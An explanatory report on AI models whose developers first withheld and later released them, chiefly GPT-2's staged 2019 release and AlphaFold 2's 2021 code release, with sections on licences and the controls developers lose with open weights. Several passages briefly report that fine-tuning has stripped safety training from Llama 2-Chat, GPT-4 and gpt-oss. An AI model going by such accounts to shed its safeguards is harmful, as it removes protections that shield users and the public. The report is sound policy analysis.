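# AI models first withheld by their developers and later released with open weights

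## What it means to withhold a model and release it later

The developer of an AI model can publish it in full, publish parts of it, sell access to it, or keep it private. Since 2019, several leading developers have withheld a model and then changed course. OpenAI withheld the largest version of its text generator GPT-2 and published it nine months later. Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, without its code, and released the code after scientists protested. These changes bear on the dispute about how openly companies should share AI, because they show how a developer judged the same model, or a close relative of it, at two different times.

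### What a developer can publish or keep

Training a model means running data through it and repeatedly adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Anyone who has the weights, the code that runs them and enough hardware has a working copy of the model. The weights are stored as a file. The larger of two models that OpenAI released in 2025 has about 117 billion weights in a file of 61 gibibytes, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and it fits on a single high-end graphics processor. Copying such a file costs almost nothing, but the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

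The paper, the code and the training data each let an outsider do something different. A well-funded team can use a paper that describes the method to try to build a new model with similar abilities, but it has to find its own data, computers and engineers. The code may be inference code, which runs a finished model and is of little use without the weights, or training code, which builds a new model but still needs data and a great deal of computing power. Researchers can use the training data to trace a model's biases to their origin. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that researchers can also use it to check whether test questions appeared in training, which would inflate the score.

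Releasing the weights is the only way to give others the model itself. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes the weights from material that helps outsiders analyse a model's risks and material that helps them replicate it. Developers may withhold training data because of intellectual property, consent or privacy. Solaiman gives competition, intellectual property and misuse as the likely reasons for withholding replication material, such as training code and settings.

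### From hosted access to free download

Under hosted access, the model's weights stay on the developer's computers, and users send requests and receive answers through a website or a programming interface (API). Some hosts also let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data), while the host keeps the resulting weights. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Thinking Machines, an AI company that runs such a service, treats this kind of access as a stage between an ordinary API and open weights.

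A developer can also offer a gated download, giving the weights only to applicants it approves, as Google DeepMind does with AlphaFold 3. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) uses "non-gated" for weights that anyone is free to download. Gated weights can still leak because, as Solaiman notes, the developer cannot fully monitor whether an approved user passes them to a friend. The weights of a hosted model can also leak before their planned release. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion in hosted form, with the weights to follow, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

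A model that is free to download can still be hard to run. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that running Llama 3.1 405B, a very large open model from Meta, takes at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, even with the weights stored at reduced precision. The chips alone cost about $200,000. Renting cloud machines is often more practical. The smaller of OpenAI's two 2025 open-weight models, by contrast, runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory.

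### Open weights, open source and licences

An open-weight model is one whose weights outsiders can download, whether or not the developer publishes the training data and code. Most such models are not open source, though people often call them that. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the widely used definition of open-source software, published an *Open Source AI Definition* in 2024. To meet it, a developer must let anyone use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. The developer must also supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

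Critics object to accepting information about the data in place of the data itself. The security writer Bruce Schneier argues in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* that a neural network's training data is its source code, so a definition that lets developers leave some of it out makes no sense. The Initiative answers that it wants open-source AI to exist in fields where the law prevents people from sharing data. Many well-known releases would fail on either view. Bengio and colleagues observe, for example, that Meta's Llama models come with restrictive licences and without training code. Critics use the term "open washing" for claims of openness that cover only some of the requirements, as Foster (2025) notes in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*.

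Every download also comes with a licence, the contract that sets out what the user may do. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) divides current licences into permissive and custom ones. Under a permissive licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0, anyone may use, modify, sell and redistribute the model, provided they keep the notice. Custom licences add conditions. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, requires a separate agreement from companies that serve the model to others once they pass $20 million in revenue. Meta requires users of Llama 4 to display "Built with Llama". Other developers forbid particular uses. A non-commercial licence allows research but forbids use for profit, so it barely restricts a university laboratory but makes the model nearly worthless to a company.

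It is unclear how far these licence terms bind people. Lambert notes that courts have tested few of them, and Kapoor and colleagues describe restrictions on the use of downloaded models as hard to enforce and easy for malicious actors to ignore. A licence will probably still influence a firm that has lawyers.

### Three kinds of reversal

A reversal is a release of weights, or an easing of the terms on them, by a developer that had earlier refused or restricted it. It can take three forms:

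- Same-model release: the developer later publishes the very model it withheld, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.
- Sibling release: the developer publishes a smaller, older or separately trained relative and keeps its best model closed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss while its o3 model stayed on its own servers.
- Easier licence terms: the developer relaxes the conditions on weights that people could already download, or on the next generation of them, as Google did when it dropped its custom terms for the Gemma models and put Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0.

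These cases are not equally strong evidence that a developer changed its mind. In a same-model release, the developer gives up the very model it withheld, though by then there may be less reason to withhold it. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones, so a model withheld for a year may be no better than one already freely available. A developer can release a sibling model without changing its mind about its best one. Easier licence terms mostly affect who may earn money from a model, and they hardly change the risk of misuse if the files were already public.

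A release that the developer promised from the start is not a reversal, because the developer never refused it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives the idea a formal shape. One of the four release policies in Commey's model hands the weights to selected defenders at once (people who maintain important software, say) and to the public at a scheduled time τ. The head start is worth something only if the defenders have their protection in place at a time T_P that comes before the public release and also before T_S, the moment when well-equipped attackers get an equivalent model from somewhere else:

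T_P < min(T_S, τ)

The laboratory in this model commits to a release date in advance, so when it releases the weights on that date, it is following a plan.

Staged release, in which a developer moves from smaller versions or narrower access to larger versions or wider access, is harder to classify. Some developers set the timetable in advance. Others hold a review between stages and might stop at any of them. Thinking Machines, for example, writes that its stages are "not a fixed sequence that automatically ends with releasing the model's weights". Whether a staged release counts as a reversal depends on what the developer committed to when it first withheld the model. There was no reversal if the developer named a date or condition for release and then met it. If it said only that it would reconsider, the later release counts as a reversal, so this report includes GPT-2 even though it came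 out in stages.

### Why developers hold back, and why they can wait

Developers withhold models because people might misuse them, because it is hard to charge for a model that anyone can download for free, and because rivals could build on the work. Commey writes a private laboratory's calculation as U = π − χJ, where π is the profit under a given release policy, J is the resulting harm, and χ is the share of that harm the laboratory takes into account. Keeping a model closed may both raise π and lower J, so an outsider who sees only the decision cannot tell which of the two drove it. A laboratory may sincerely cite safety and also benefit commercially from withholding the model.

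Whatever its reason for withholding a model, a developer can still release the weights later, but it cannot undo that release. Kapoor and colleagues write that "open release of model weights is irreversible". Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where most people look for models, can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues regard removal as a real barrier to casual users. But people who have already downloaded the model can keep their copies and share them over peer-to-peer networks without the developer's consent.

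A developer can release a withheld model later but cannot withdraw weights it has published, so an undecided developer has a reason to wait even if the danger is small. Thinking Machines reasons similarly that a model held back today may become less risky as defences improve, and that the company can then release its weights.

Delaying a release also has drawbacks, and it may hurt defenders more than attackers. Suppose well-funded attackers and ordinary defenders are both denied a model and look for a substitute. Both might use a competitor's release or distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), and attackers might also steal the weights. Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant rate. Restriction then gives attackers more expected time with the capability than defenders exactly when the attackers' rate is higher. At Commey's baseline rates, which are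 assumed rather than measured, attackers wait 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43. Commey cautions that this result does not settle the matter in favour of release, because publication also equips opportunists who would never have found a substitute on their own.

### What a host gives up

Toh and Jain (2026) argue in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the most capable models should stay off public download sites, mainly because developers lose several controls over each downloaded copy. The table lists the main controls they lose.

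| Control | While the developer hosts the model | Once others have the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | It can watch usage and investigate abuse | By default it sees nothing of what people do with their copies |
| Limiting and revoking access | It can slow a user down or cut one off | Existing copies keep working |
| Updating safeguards | It can change the filters for everyone at once | It can offer a fix, which users are free to ignore |
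| Retiring the model | It can switch the model off | It can only stop offering new downloads |

A developer can cut off access to a model while it keeps the weights to itself, but it cannot disable copies that other people have downloaded. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

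Releasing a model's weights affects its safeguards most, because users can remove them as well as decline to update them. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. A safety test of the original model therefore reveals little about the versions others will make from it. OpenAI acknowledges in its gpt-oss model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past refusals, and that the company would have no way to add protections or revoke access.

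The contrast is only partial. Zhan and colleagues removed GPT-4's protections through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, although OpenAI could detect such an attempt and close the account. Many open models also run on commercial hosting platforms whose operators know which model they are serving. Kapoor and colleagues think developers might arrange some monitoring with those platforms, but they are much less hopeful about monitoring models that people run on their own machines.

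Some users prefer open models because they lack the developer's controls. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers does not have to send patient records to anyone. A researcher with a copy of the weights can repeat an experiment on the same model years later. Developers of closed models regularly retire old versions, which Kapoor and colleagues say undermines reproducible science.

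## How OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, 2019

OpenAI announced its text generator GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and said in the same blog post that it would not release the trained model. AI researchers at the time usually published a paper, the code and the trained model together, and the name OpenAI seemed to imply that the laboratory would do the same. Over the next nine months, OpenAI published the model in four sizes, ending with the largest.

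### What OpenAI published in February and what it kept

GPT-2 continues a text by predicting the next word, adding it, and predicting again. OpenAI trained the full version, which has 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. As a rough filter for quality, OpenAI used only pages linked in Reddit posts with an approval score of at least three.

*Better language models and their implications* (2019) described GPT-2 output that stayed coherent for a page or more. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half of the attempts were reasonable. GPT-2 did worse on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. It also broke records on several language tests without training on their data. It scored 63% on LAMBADA, which tests the ability to supply the last word of a passage. The previous record was 59%, and the human score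 was above 95%.

OpenAI published a technical paper, the code for generating text and a much smaller version of the model. It withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the larger versions. The reason it gave was that people might use large language models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", and it listed four misuses:

- writing misleading news articles
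- impersonating people online
- automating abusive or faked posts on social media
- automating spam and phishing, in which a fraudulent message tricks people into giving up passwords or money

OpenAI conceded that some researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what such systems might do. It called the decision to withhold the model an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

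OpenAI had a less obvious commercial motive for withholding GPT-2 than developers had in most later cases, because it sold no access to the model and had no product built on it. Critics suspected that OpenAI wanted publicity.

OpenAI's February post gave no timetable for releasing the larger versions and promised only to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months. In May, OpenAI adopted the term "staged release", a change that MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described as a revision of the company's stance. The case therefore counts as a reversal, even though OpenAI later wrote of completing its "original staged release plan".

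### Four releases in nine months

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI said about the step |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Small enough for researchers to experiment with safely |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model this capable |
| August | 774 million | Partners were studying the full model, and several groups had replicated it |
| November | 1.5 billion | Readers found its text barely more credible than that of the August version, and no strong evidence of misuse had appeared |

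The first two sizes often appear as 117 and 345 million, because OpenAI miscounted and later corrected the figures.

In May OpenAI judged the 355-million-parameter version riskier than the smallest one but much less risky than the full model. It said it had weighed factors including how easily people could get coherent text from each size, how soon others might publish something similar, and how much demand there was for good uses. It also published about 250,000 output samples for each model size and sampling setting, including the full model, so outsiders could work on detecting GPT-2's text before they had its weights.

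By August OpenAI expected to release the full model "in a few months", but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change this. Four research institutions had the full model by then. Cornell University studied whether its text deceived readers, and the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism studied how extremists could use it. The University of Oregon examined its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether detectors still worked after the model was fine-tuned.

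OpenAI picked these partners and decided what to do with their results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, proposes instead that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, so that auditors can share unflattering results without fear of losing it.

### What the reviews found

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell ran the surveys. In their first published result, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked the best samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign might. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage, Clark and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's full account of the process, reports that readers found hand-picked texts from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of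 the time, and those from the two larger versions about 75% of the time.

Kreps and McCain then had software produce the articles without the human editor, which is closer to how a spammer would work. About 200 people per model rated the articles' credibility on a ten-point scale. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model.

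OpenAI drew opposite conclusions from the two rounds. In August it wrote that the research made it more cautious about releasing language models. In November it wrote that the new scores made it "more inclined to release", because the last increase in size added only 0.19 points. The previous increase, released in August, had added 0.65. The comparison was reasonable in that the 774-million-parameter version was already public, so only the extra harm from the full model mattered. But a developer that compares each release only with the one before it can make a series of small increases without ever assessing their combined harm.

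OpenAI had less success with detecting GPT-2's text. Its early detectors distinguished the text from human writing with 74% to 97% accuracy, depending on the model's size and how it sampled words. For the November release, OpenAI adapted RoBERTa, an existing language model, into a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text. In August it had estimated that a working system would need at least 99.9%.

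If a website receives 10,000 articles, 100 of them written by a machine, a detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds will flag 95 of the machine-written articles and 495 written by people. About five in six of the flagged articles will therefore be human-written. A detector that is right 99.9% of the time would flag about 100 machine-written articles and 10 human ones. OpenAI acknowledged that its detector was not good enough to use alone, but it published the full model anyway, partly so that others could improve on the detector.

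The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on the writings of four ideologies (white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism) and got synthetic propaganda for each. This showed that extremists could use the model in this way, but not whether any of them wanted to when they could write their own propaganda.

OpenAI monitored online forums for signs that people were misusing GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues sorted potential attackers into three tiers by skill and funding: amateurs with few resources, people able to build a malicious product such as a spam tool, and "advanced persistent threats", the skilled and well-funded groups that often work for states. They saw people discuss misuse, mostly after the publicity in February and mostly with little understanding of the technology, but found no malicious code and no working operation. State-backed groups do not plan in public forums,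 so the search covered the least capable attackers best. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

### Students reproduce the model

Withholding GPT-2 could delay access to such a model only while other people found it hard to build. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced a copy of the full model. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) Leahy put the work at about 200 hours and the personal cost at €600 to €800. Google provided the computing, which was the expensive part, for free through a research programme. Leahy planned to publish the weights on 1 July unless someone gave a convincing reason not to.

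The copy turned out to be poor. With help from OpenAI, Leahy measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is hesitating between at each step, so lower is better. Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) gives these results:

| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, and attributed the copy's weaker performance to differences in the training set-up. After talking with others, Leahy decided not to release the model because someone might use even a weak copy as a shortcut to a stronger one.

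Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did better in August, despite having no earlier experience with language models. *OpenGPT-2*, their paper with colleagues, reports perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most test sets and puts the cost of training at about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google again donated. They published the weights, so anyone could download a 1.5-billion-parameter model close to the one OpenAI was still holding back.

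The students rebuilt the training data by following OpenAI's description of its Reddit filter. They converted text into the model's units with a tool that OpenAI had released alongside the small versions, and they adapted the training code of Grover, a similar model from another laboratory. Withholding the full model slowed replication but did not prevent it, because OpenAI had published much of its method.

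OpenAI had expected others to reproduce GPT-2, and by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. In February it could reasonably assume that only a few well-equipped laboratories were capable of this, but six months later students with a generous sponsor had done it with OpenGPT-2. Leahy's failure showed that access to hardware and the published paper did not guarantee a good copy. Still, one public success removed most of the protection that withholding the weights had offered. By November larger models were also public, and OpenAI said it was finishing the staged release mainly to give other developers a complete example and to help people detect GPT-2's output.

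### Grover and the case for releasing generators

The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington introduced Grover in May 2019. It writes a fake news article from a headline, a date and the name of a publication. Its three sizes match GPT-2's smallest, second-smallest and largest versions, and training the largest cost about $25,000. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) asked people to rate how trustworthy articles seemed on a scale of one to three. Propaganda written by humans scored 2.19, and Grover's rewritten versions scored 2.42. Grover's imitations of ordinary news seemed less trustworthy than real news.

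Zellers and colleagues concluded that developers should release such generators, because the best detector of Grover's articles was Grover itself. The largest version, adapted for detection, was right 92% of the time, compared with 73% for the best alternative. Part of that lead came from its size, so defenders benefited most from having the largest model. Among medium-sized detectors tested against the largest generator, Grover scored about 80% and a GPT-2 detector 70%. The largest Grover detector scored 12 points higher than the medium one.

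The most serious technical objection to OpenAI's policy, which Cohen made in MIT Technology Review, was that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. Another Grover experiment weakens this objection. A detector trained on only a handful of articles from the largest generator did no better than chance. Adding examples from the medium version raised its accuracy to about 78%, about two-thirds of the way from chance to the 92% reached with plenty of examples from the largest generator. OpenAI's staged release gave defenders smaller versions of GPT-2 from the start, and from May it also gave them samples of the full model's output.

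Zellers and colleagues also kept the larger versions off public download at first and gave the models to researchers. MIT Technology Review described this as a staged release too. The two laboratories had different views on openness but followed nearly the same practice, and they disagreed mostly about how much alarm to raise.

### The criticism and OpenAI's reply

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, recalled five years later in the *Import AI* essay *GPT2, Five Years On* (Clark, 2024) that critics saw the release as strange marketing for a trinket, an offence against academic norms, or the work of young people making claims about a world they did not understand. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, applauded the intention but doubted that "all the fanfare was warranted". Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought releasing the model in stages did little good because it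 was so easy to replicate, but might set a useful precedent.

OpenAI defended the staged release as a precedent. Clark told MIT Technology Review in 2019 that if researchers ever built a truly dangerous system, they would need past examples of how to handle one, and that OpenAI was creating its own because AI had none. GPT-2 would probably do little damage, which made it easier to practise on. In its February post, the company had pointed to biotechnology and computer security, where researchers had long debated when to publish dangerous findings.

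Some developers followed OpenAI's example, including Leahy, who changed his mind. Hugging Face decided in May against releasing a large GPT-2 model of its own. The start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator and noted that this matched what OpenAI and the Grover team had made public. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Dario Amodei, who signed the February post and now runs Anthropic, says the company held back its Mythos model for four months. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI now fear that some unreleased models are too unsafe to release at all, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. OpenAI did not repeat the full sequence of staged releases, and it published no other large language model's weights until 2025.

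Clark now thinks the policy also backfired, because breaking with custom gave people a reason to prove OpenAI wrong. He suspects that an ordinary release would have led to fewer copies. OpenGPT-2, subtitled *We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too*, fits this account well. The Grover team had different motives, though they thanked OpenAI for drawing attention to machine-written disinformation. Clark was well placed to judge, but his claim remains a guess because nobody can test what an ordinary release would have done.

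### Whether the absence of misuse proved the caution wrong

OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse during the nine months, and it is tempting to conclude that the danger was imaginary. How much the finding proves depends on how likely OpenAI was to notice misuse if it occurred. Let p be the probability, before anyone looks, that somebody is misusing the model, and d the chance that monitoring would catch it. If monitoring finds nothing and raises no false alarms, the probability falls to

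p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If, for illustration, the probability of misuse (p) was 30% before monitoring, and monitoring catches nine cases in ten, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 4%. If monitoring catches only one case in five, the probability is still about 26%. OpenAI's monitoring may have been closer to the higher detection rate for amateurs boasting on forums, but it was surely closer to the lower rate for a state's propaganda office.

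Until August, OpenAI was looking for misuse of smaller versions of GPT-2, so its results were weak evidence of what would have happened if it had released the full model in February.

The years after November 2019 are a better test, because by then anyone could use the full model. Clark concludes that every misuse on OpenAI's list eventually happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and with less severe effects than OpenAI had feared. The most disruptive use so far, in Clark's view, was producing low-grade text in bulk to make money online, which the list had missed. Clark also thinks OpenAI pictured attackers as skilled and well equipped as itself, whereas misuse spread once simple interfaces let anybody use the technology. Because Clark helped make the decision, this is strong evidence that OpenAI overestimated the danger of GPT-2.

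Waiting was not necessarily a mistake, even if the feared harms never occurred. A fair judgment weighs the drawbacks of the delay against what OpenAI could reasonably have feared in February, when waiting would also bring it information. The drawbacks were modest. Researchers went without the full weights for nine months, or about six if OpenGPT-2 was an adequate substitute, and had smaller versions and sample texts in the meantime.

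The evidence for the warning was the weaker part of OpenAI's case. OpenAI was asking others to accept a departure from their norms, and it needed more evidence than it gave. In February it named four misuses but, as Clark concedes, did not run enough experiments to justify each of them. Critics could examine its study of fake news articles, but it had no experiment to support its claim about impersonation.

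The delay could not have lasted, because training costs fell sharply. Clark estimates that a model which cost around $50,000 to train in 2019 would have cost about $250 in 2024. By May 2024, a programmer could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*).

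## AlphaFold 2 and the release of its code, 2020–2022

In November 2020, a year after OpenAI published the last version of GPT-2, Alphabet's London laboratory DeepMind presented the results of AlphaFold 2. The model predicts the shapes of proteins, and biologists were eager to use it. DeepMind published the code and the trained weights in July 2021. For most of the seven and a half months in between, it left the question of access open, but unlike OpenAI, it never announced that it was withholding the model.

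### Predicting a protein's shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does in the body. Finding one shape by experiment, for example with X-ray crystallography, can take years and require equipment costing millions of dollars. In late 2020 scientists had the amino acid sequences of about 180 million proteins but the structures of only about 170,000, according to DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020), the post that announced the model. In theory the sequence determines the shape, so a computer should be able to predict the shape from the sequence. Programs look for patterns in the sequences of related proteins, because a typical protein could fold in an estimated 10^300 ways, too many to try one by one. If two amino acids far apart on the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch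 in the folded protein.

Researchers measure progress in protein structure prediction at CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994. The organisers hand out the sequences of about 100 proteins whose structures laboratories are still determining or have just determined but not published, so teams cannot look up the answers or train on them. About 100 teams submit predictions, and independent scientists compare these with the experimental results.

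The main score is the global distance test, which runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted chain over the real one as closely as they can and count how many amino acids land near their true positions. The usual version averages the percentages that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre):

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

If a prediction places 75% of a protein's amino acids within 1 ångström of their measured positions, 95% within 2 and all of them within 4, it scores 92.5. According to the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi (*AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, 2020), random predictions score about 20. A score of about 50 means the overall layout is right, and scores above 90 require the small details to be right too.

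At the 14th contest, CASP14, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 and made the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets. The first AlphaFold had led the 2018 contest with a median in the 50s on the hardest group of proteins, on which AlphaFold 2 scored 87. AlQuraishi had not expected scores above 90 for most targets until the late 2020s. CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020) reported that about two-thirds of AlphaFold 2's predictions scored above 90, where the remaining differences are about as large as the errors in the experiments. The organisers called the problem largely solved for single proteins, but the contest result did not cover complexes, the groups in which many proteins work.

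### What DeepMind said about access

In its announcement of AlphaFold 2 on 30 November 2020, DeepMind wrote that it was preparing a paper for a peer-reviewed journal and was "exploring how best to provide broader access". It was also working with a few specialist groups on particular diseases. Other scientists could email DeepMind to describe their needs, though it warned that it could not answer everyone. DeepMind did not mention a date or price, or say whether it would publish the new model's code or weights.

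The most specific plan DeepMind suggested was for hosted access. Fortune (2021) reported that the company had earlier discussed an interface through which academic researchers, and possibly drug companies, could request predictions from AlphaFold 2. DeepMind seems to have first publicly committed to open code on 18 June 2021, when its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, wrote on Twitter that the full paper was under review, that open-source code would accompany it, and that the company was working on broad free access.

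DeepMind later described its 2020 position as firmer than its November announcement had been. "We pledged to share our methods and provide broad, free access", Hassabis said in a statement on the day of the release. A week later, DeepMind also wrote that it had made a pledge at CASP. In the November announcement, DeepMind had promised a paper, but it had promised only to explore providing access. Its staff may have gone further in conversation at the conference. Writing just afterwards, AlQuraishi assumed that access would come, and discussed what AlphaFold 2 would do for biology "when it becomes widely available".

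DeepMind had not decided whether to release AlphaFold 2, but it never said that it would keep the model closed, so its release of the code was not a reversal like OpenAI's with GPT-2. Scientists still had to do without the model in the meantime, and some people feared that DeepMind would sell it.

AlQuraishi complained that DeepMind's 2020 presentation "barely resembled a methods talk". After the 2018 contest, DeepMind had given two talks with enough detail for many groups to reproduce its results right away, and its staff had answered questions freely. AlQuraishi thought that withholding detail in 2020 fell short of academic standards and was unnecessary for a laboratory so far ahead, and he warned that DeepMind could lose the field's goodwill.

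Some delay was to be expected, because peer review takes months and the contest version was awkward to share. AlQuraishi relays Hassabis's estimate that predicting one protein took 5 to 40 graphics processors running for hours or days, and calls that amount of computing "insane". Portside's *Deep Mind's AI for Protein Structure Is Coming to the Masses* reports that DeepMind had made the program about 16 times faster by the time it published the code.

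### How Baker's group built RoseTTAFold

David Baker's group at the University of Washington had come a distant second at CASP14, with 92.1 points to AlphaFold 2's 244.0 in the overall ranking, according to the 2025 review *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*. "It felt like I just lost my job," Minkyung Baek, a postdoctoral researcher in the group, told Endpoints News for the article *'They have shown that this is not some impossible thing'*. Baek became the lead author of RoseTTAFold, the program the group developed in response to AlphaFold 2.

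The group had no paper and no code to work from. It had a talk by John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold work, along with DeepMind's short written description and its own long experience. AlQuraishi's attempt to reconstruct the method shows how much an expert could gather from such hints:

- Earlier programs boiled the related sequences down to statistics before the neural network saw them. AlphaFold 2 worked on the sequences themselves and repeatedly chose which ones to concentrate on.
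- DeepMind trained the whole system together, from sequences to final shape, so that every part was adjusted to improve the shape.
- A late stage refined the positions of the atoms directly in three dimensions.
- The program could take known structures of similar proteins as a starting point.

AlQuraishi had to guess at how the parts fitted together. Baker's group worked out its own arrangement, with three tracks, one each for the sequence, the distances between amino acids and the three-dimensional coordinates. The tracks exchange information, so an estimated distance can change how the network processes the sequence.

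RoseTTAFold nearly matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy. UW Medicine's *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all*, the university's own announcement, says the group "largely recreated" DeepMind's performance and could compute a structure in 10 minutes. That was much faster than the hours or days DeepMind had needed at the contest, but a smaller improvement over the faster version DeepMind was about to publish.

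Baker's group posted a preprint (a paper released before peer review) in mid-June 2021 and opened a web server where anyone could submit a sequence. The Institute for Protein Design (2021), which Baker directs, reported that scientists submitted more than 4,500 proteins in about a month. The group also put its code on GitHub. As with OpenGPT-2, outsiders took only about half a year to produce a usable substitute. Baker's group had less published material to copy from than the Brown students, but far more expertise.

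*Science* published the RoseTTAFold paper online on 15 July 2021. The same day, *Nature* published *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), and DeepMind released the AlphaFold 2 code. In its announcement that day, UW Medicine still said that Baker's group had already shared its method but DeepMind had not.

The two papers had reached their journals separately. *Nature* received DeepMind's on 11 May, accepted it on 12 July and published it three days later. That is very fast for a journal, so either DeepMind or the editors probably wanted the papers to come out together.

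### Whether the rival hastened the release

The argument that Baker influenced DeepMind's decision to release the code is based mostly on timing. DeepMind had said little about access for six months. Hassabis then promised open code within days of the RoseTTAFold preprint, and DeepMind released it on the day the RoseTTAFold paper was published. By then, withholding AlphaFold 2 would have done less to protect any lead, because scientists could already use a free program that was nearly as good.

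But DeepMind had submitted its paper a month before the preprint appeared, so the preprint did not prompt its decision to publish the method. DeepMind had also published code for the first AlphaFold. A week after the AlphaFold 2 code was released, DeepMind and a European institute launched a public database of hundreds of thousands of predicted structures. They could hardly have arranged this in the month after the preprint.

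DeepMind attributes the decision to outside advice. According to *How our principles helped define AlphaFold’s release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022), the company began asking before the 2020 contest what might go wrong if it shared the model. It consulted more than 30 specialists in biology, biosecurity, bioethics, human rights and other fields. DeepMind was initially cautious about accidental or deliberate harm. The discussions persuaded it that AlphaFold would not make it meaningfully easier to cause harm with proteins, because many practical barriers remained. Many of the experts also argued strongly for free and widespread access. An internal review committee then endorsed the set of releases.

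DeepMind had considered leaving out predictions in which the model had low confidence. The biologists it consulted convinced it to include them with clear labels, so that users could judge which parts of a structure to trust.

Kavukcuoglu and colleagues give no date for the committee's decision and do not mention RoseTTAFold. They were DeepMind staff writing a year later about how well the company's principles had worked, so their failure to mention a competitor proves little. Their account of the safety review is plausible, but DeepMind's November 2020 announcement did not give safety as a reason for waiting. Critics therefore had no stated safety concerns to challenge, whereas OpenAI had named the misuses it feared on the day it withheld GPT-2.

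On this evidence, Baker's group probably did not cause the release but may have brought it forward by some weeks. The group may also have made DeepMind less inclined to offer only a hosted service. DeepMind could settle the second point by saying whether it had already committed to open code when it submitted the paper in May.

### The terms, from non-commercial weights to free use

DeepMind put the code, the weights and the predicted structures under different terms.

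| Date | What DeepMind released | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July 2021 | Code for running the model | Apache 2.0: anyone may use it, including companies |
| 15 July 2021 | Trained weights | CC BY-NC 4.0: non-commercial use only, with credit |
| 22 July 2021 | About 350,000 predicted structures | CC BY 4.0: any use, with credit |
| January 2022 | The same weights | CC BY 4.0: any use, with credit |
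| July 2022 | More than 200 million predicted structures | CC BY 4.0: any use, with credit |

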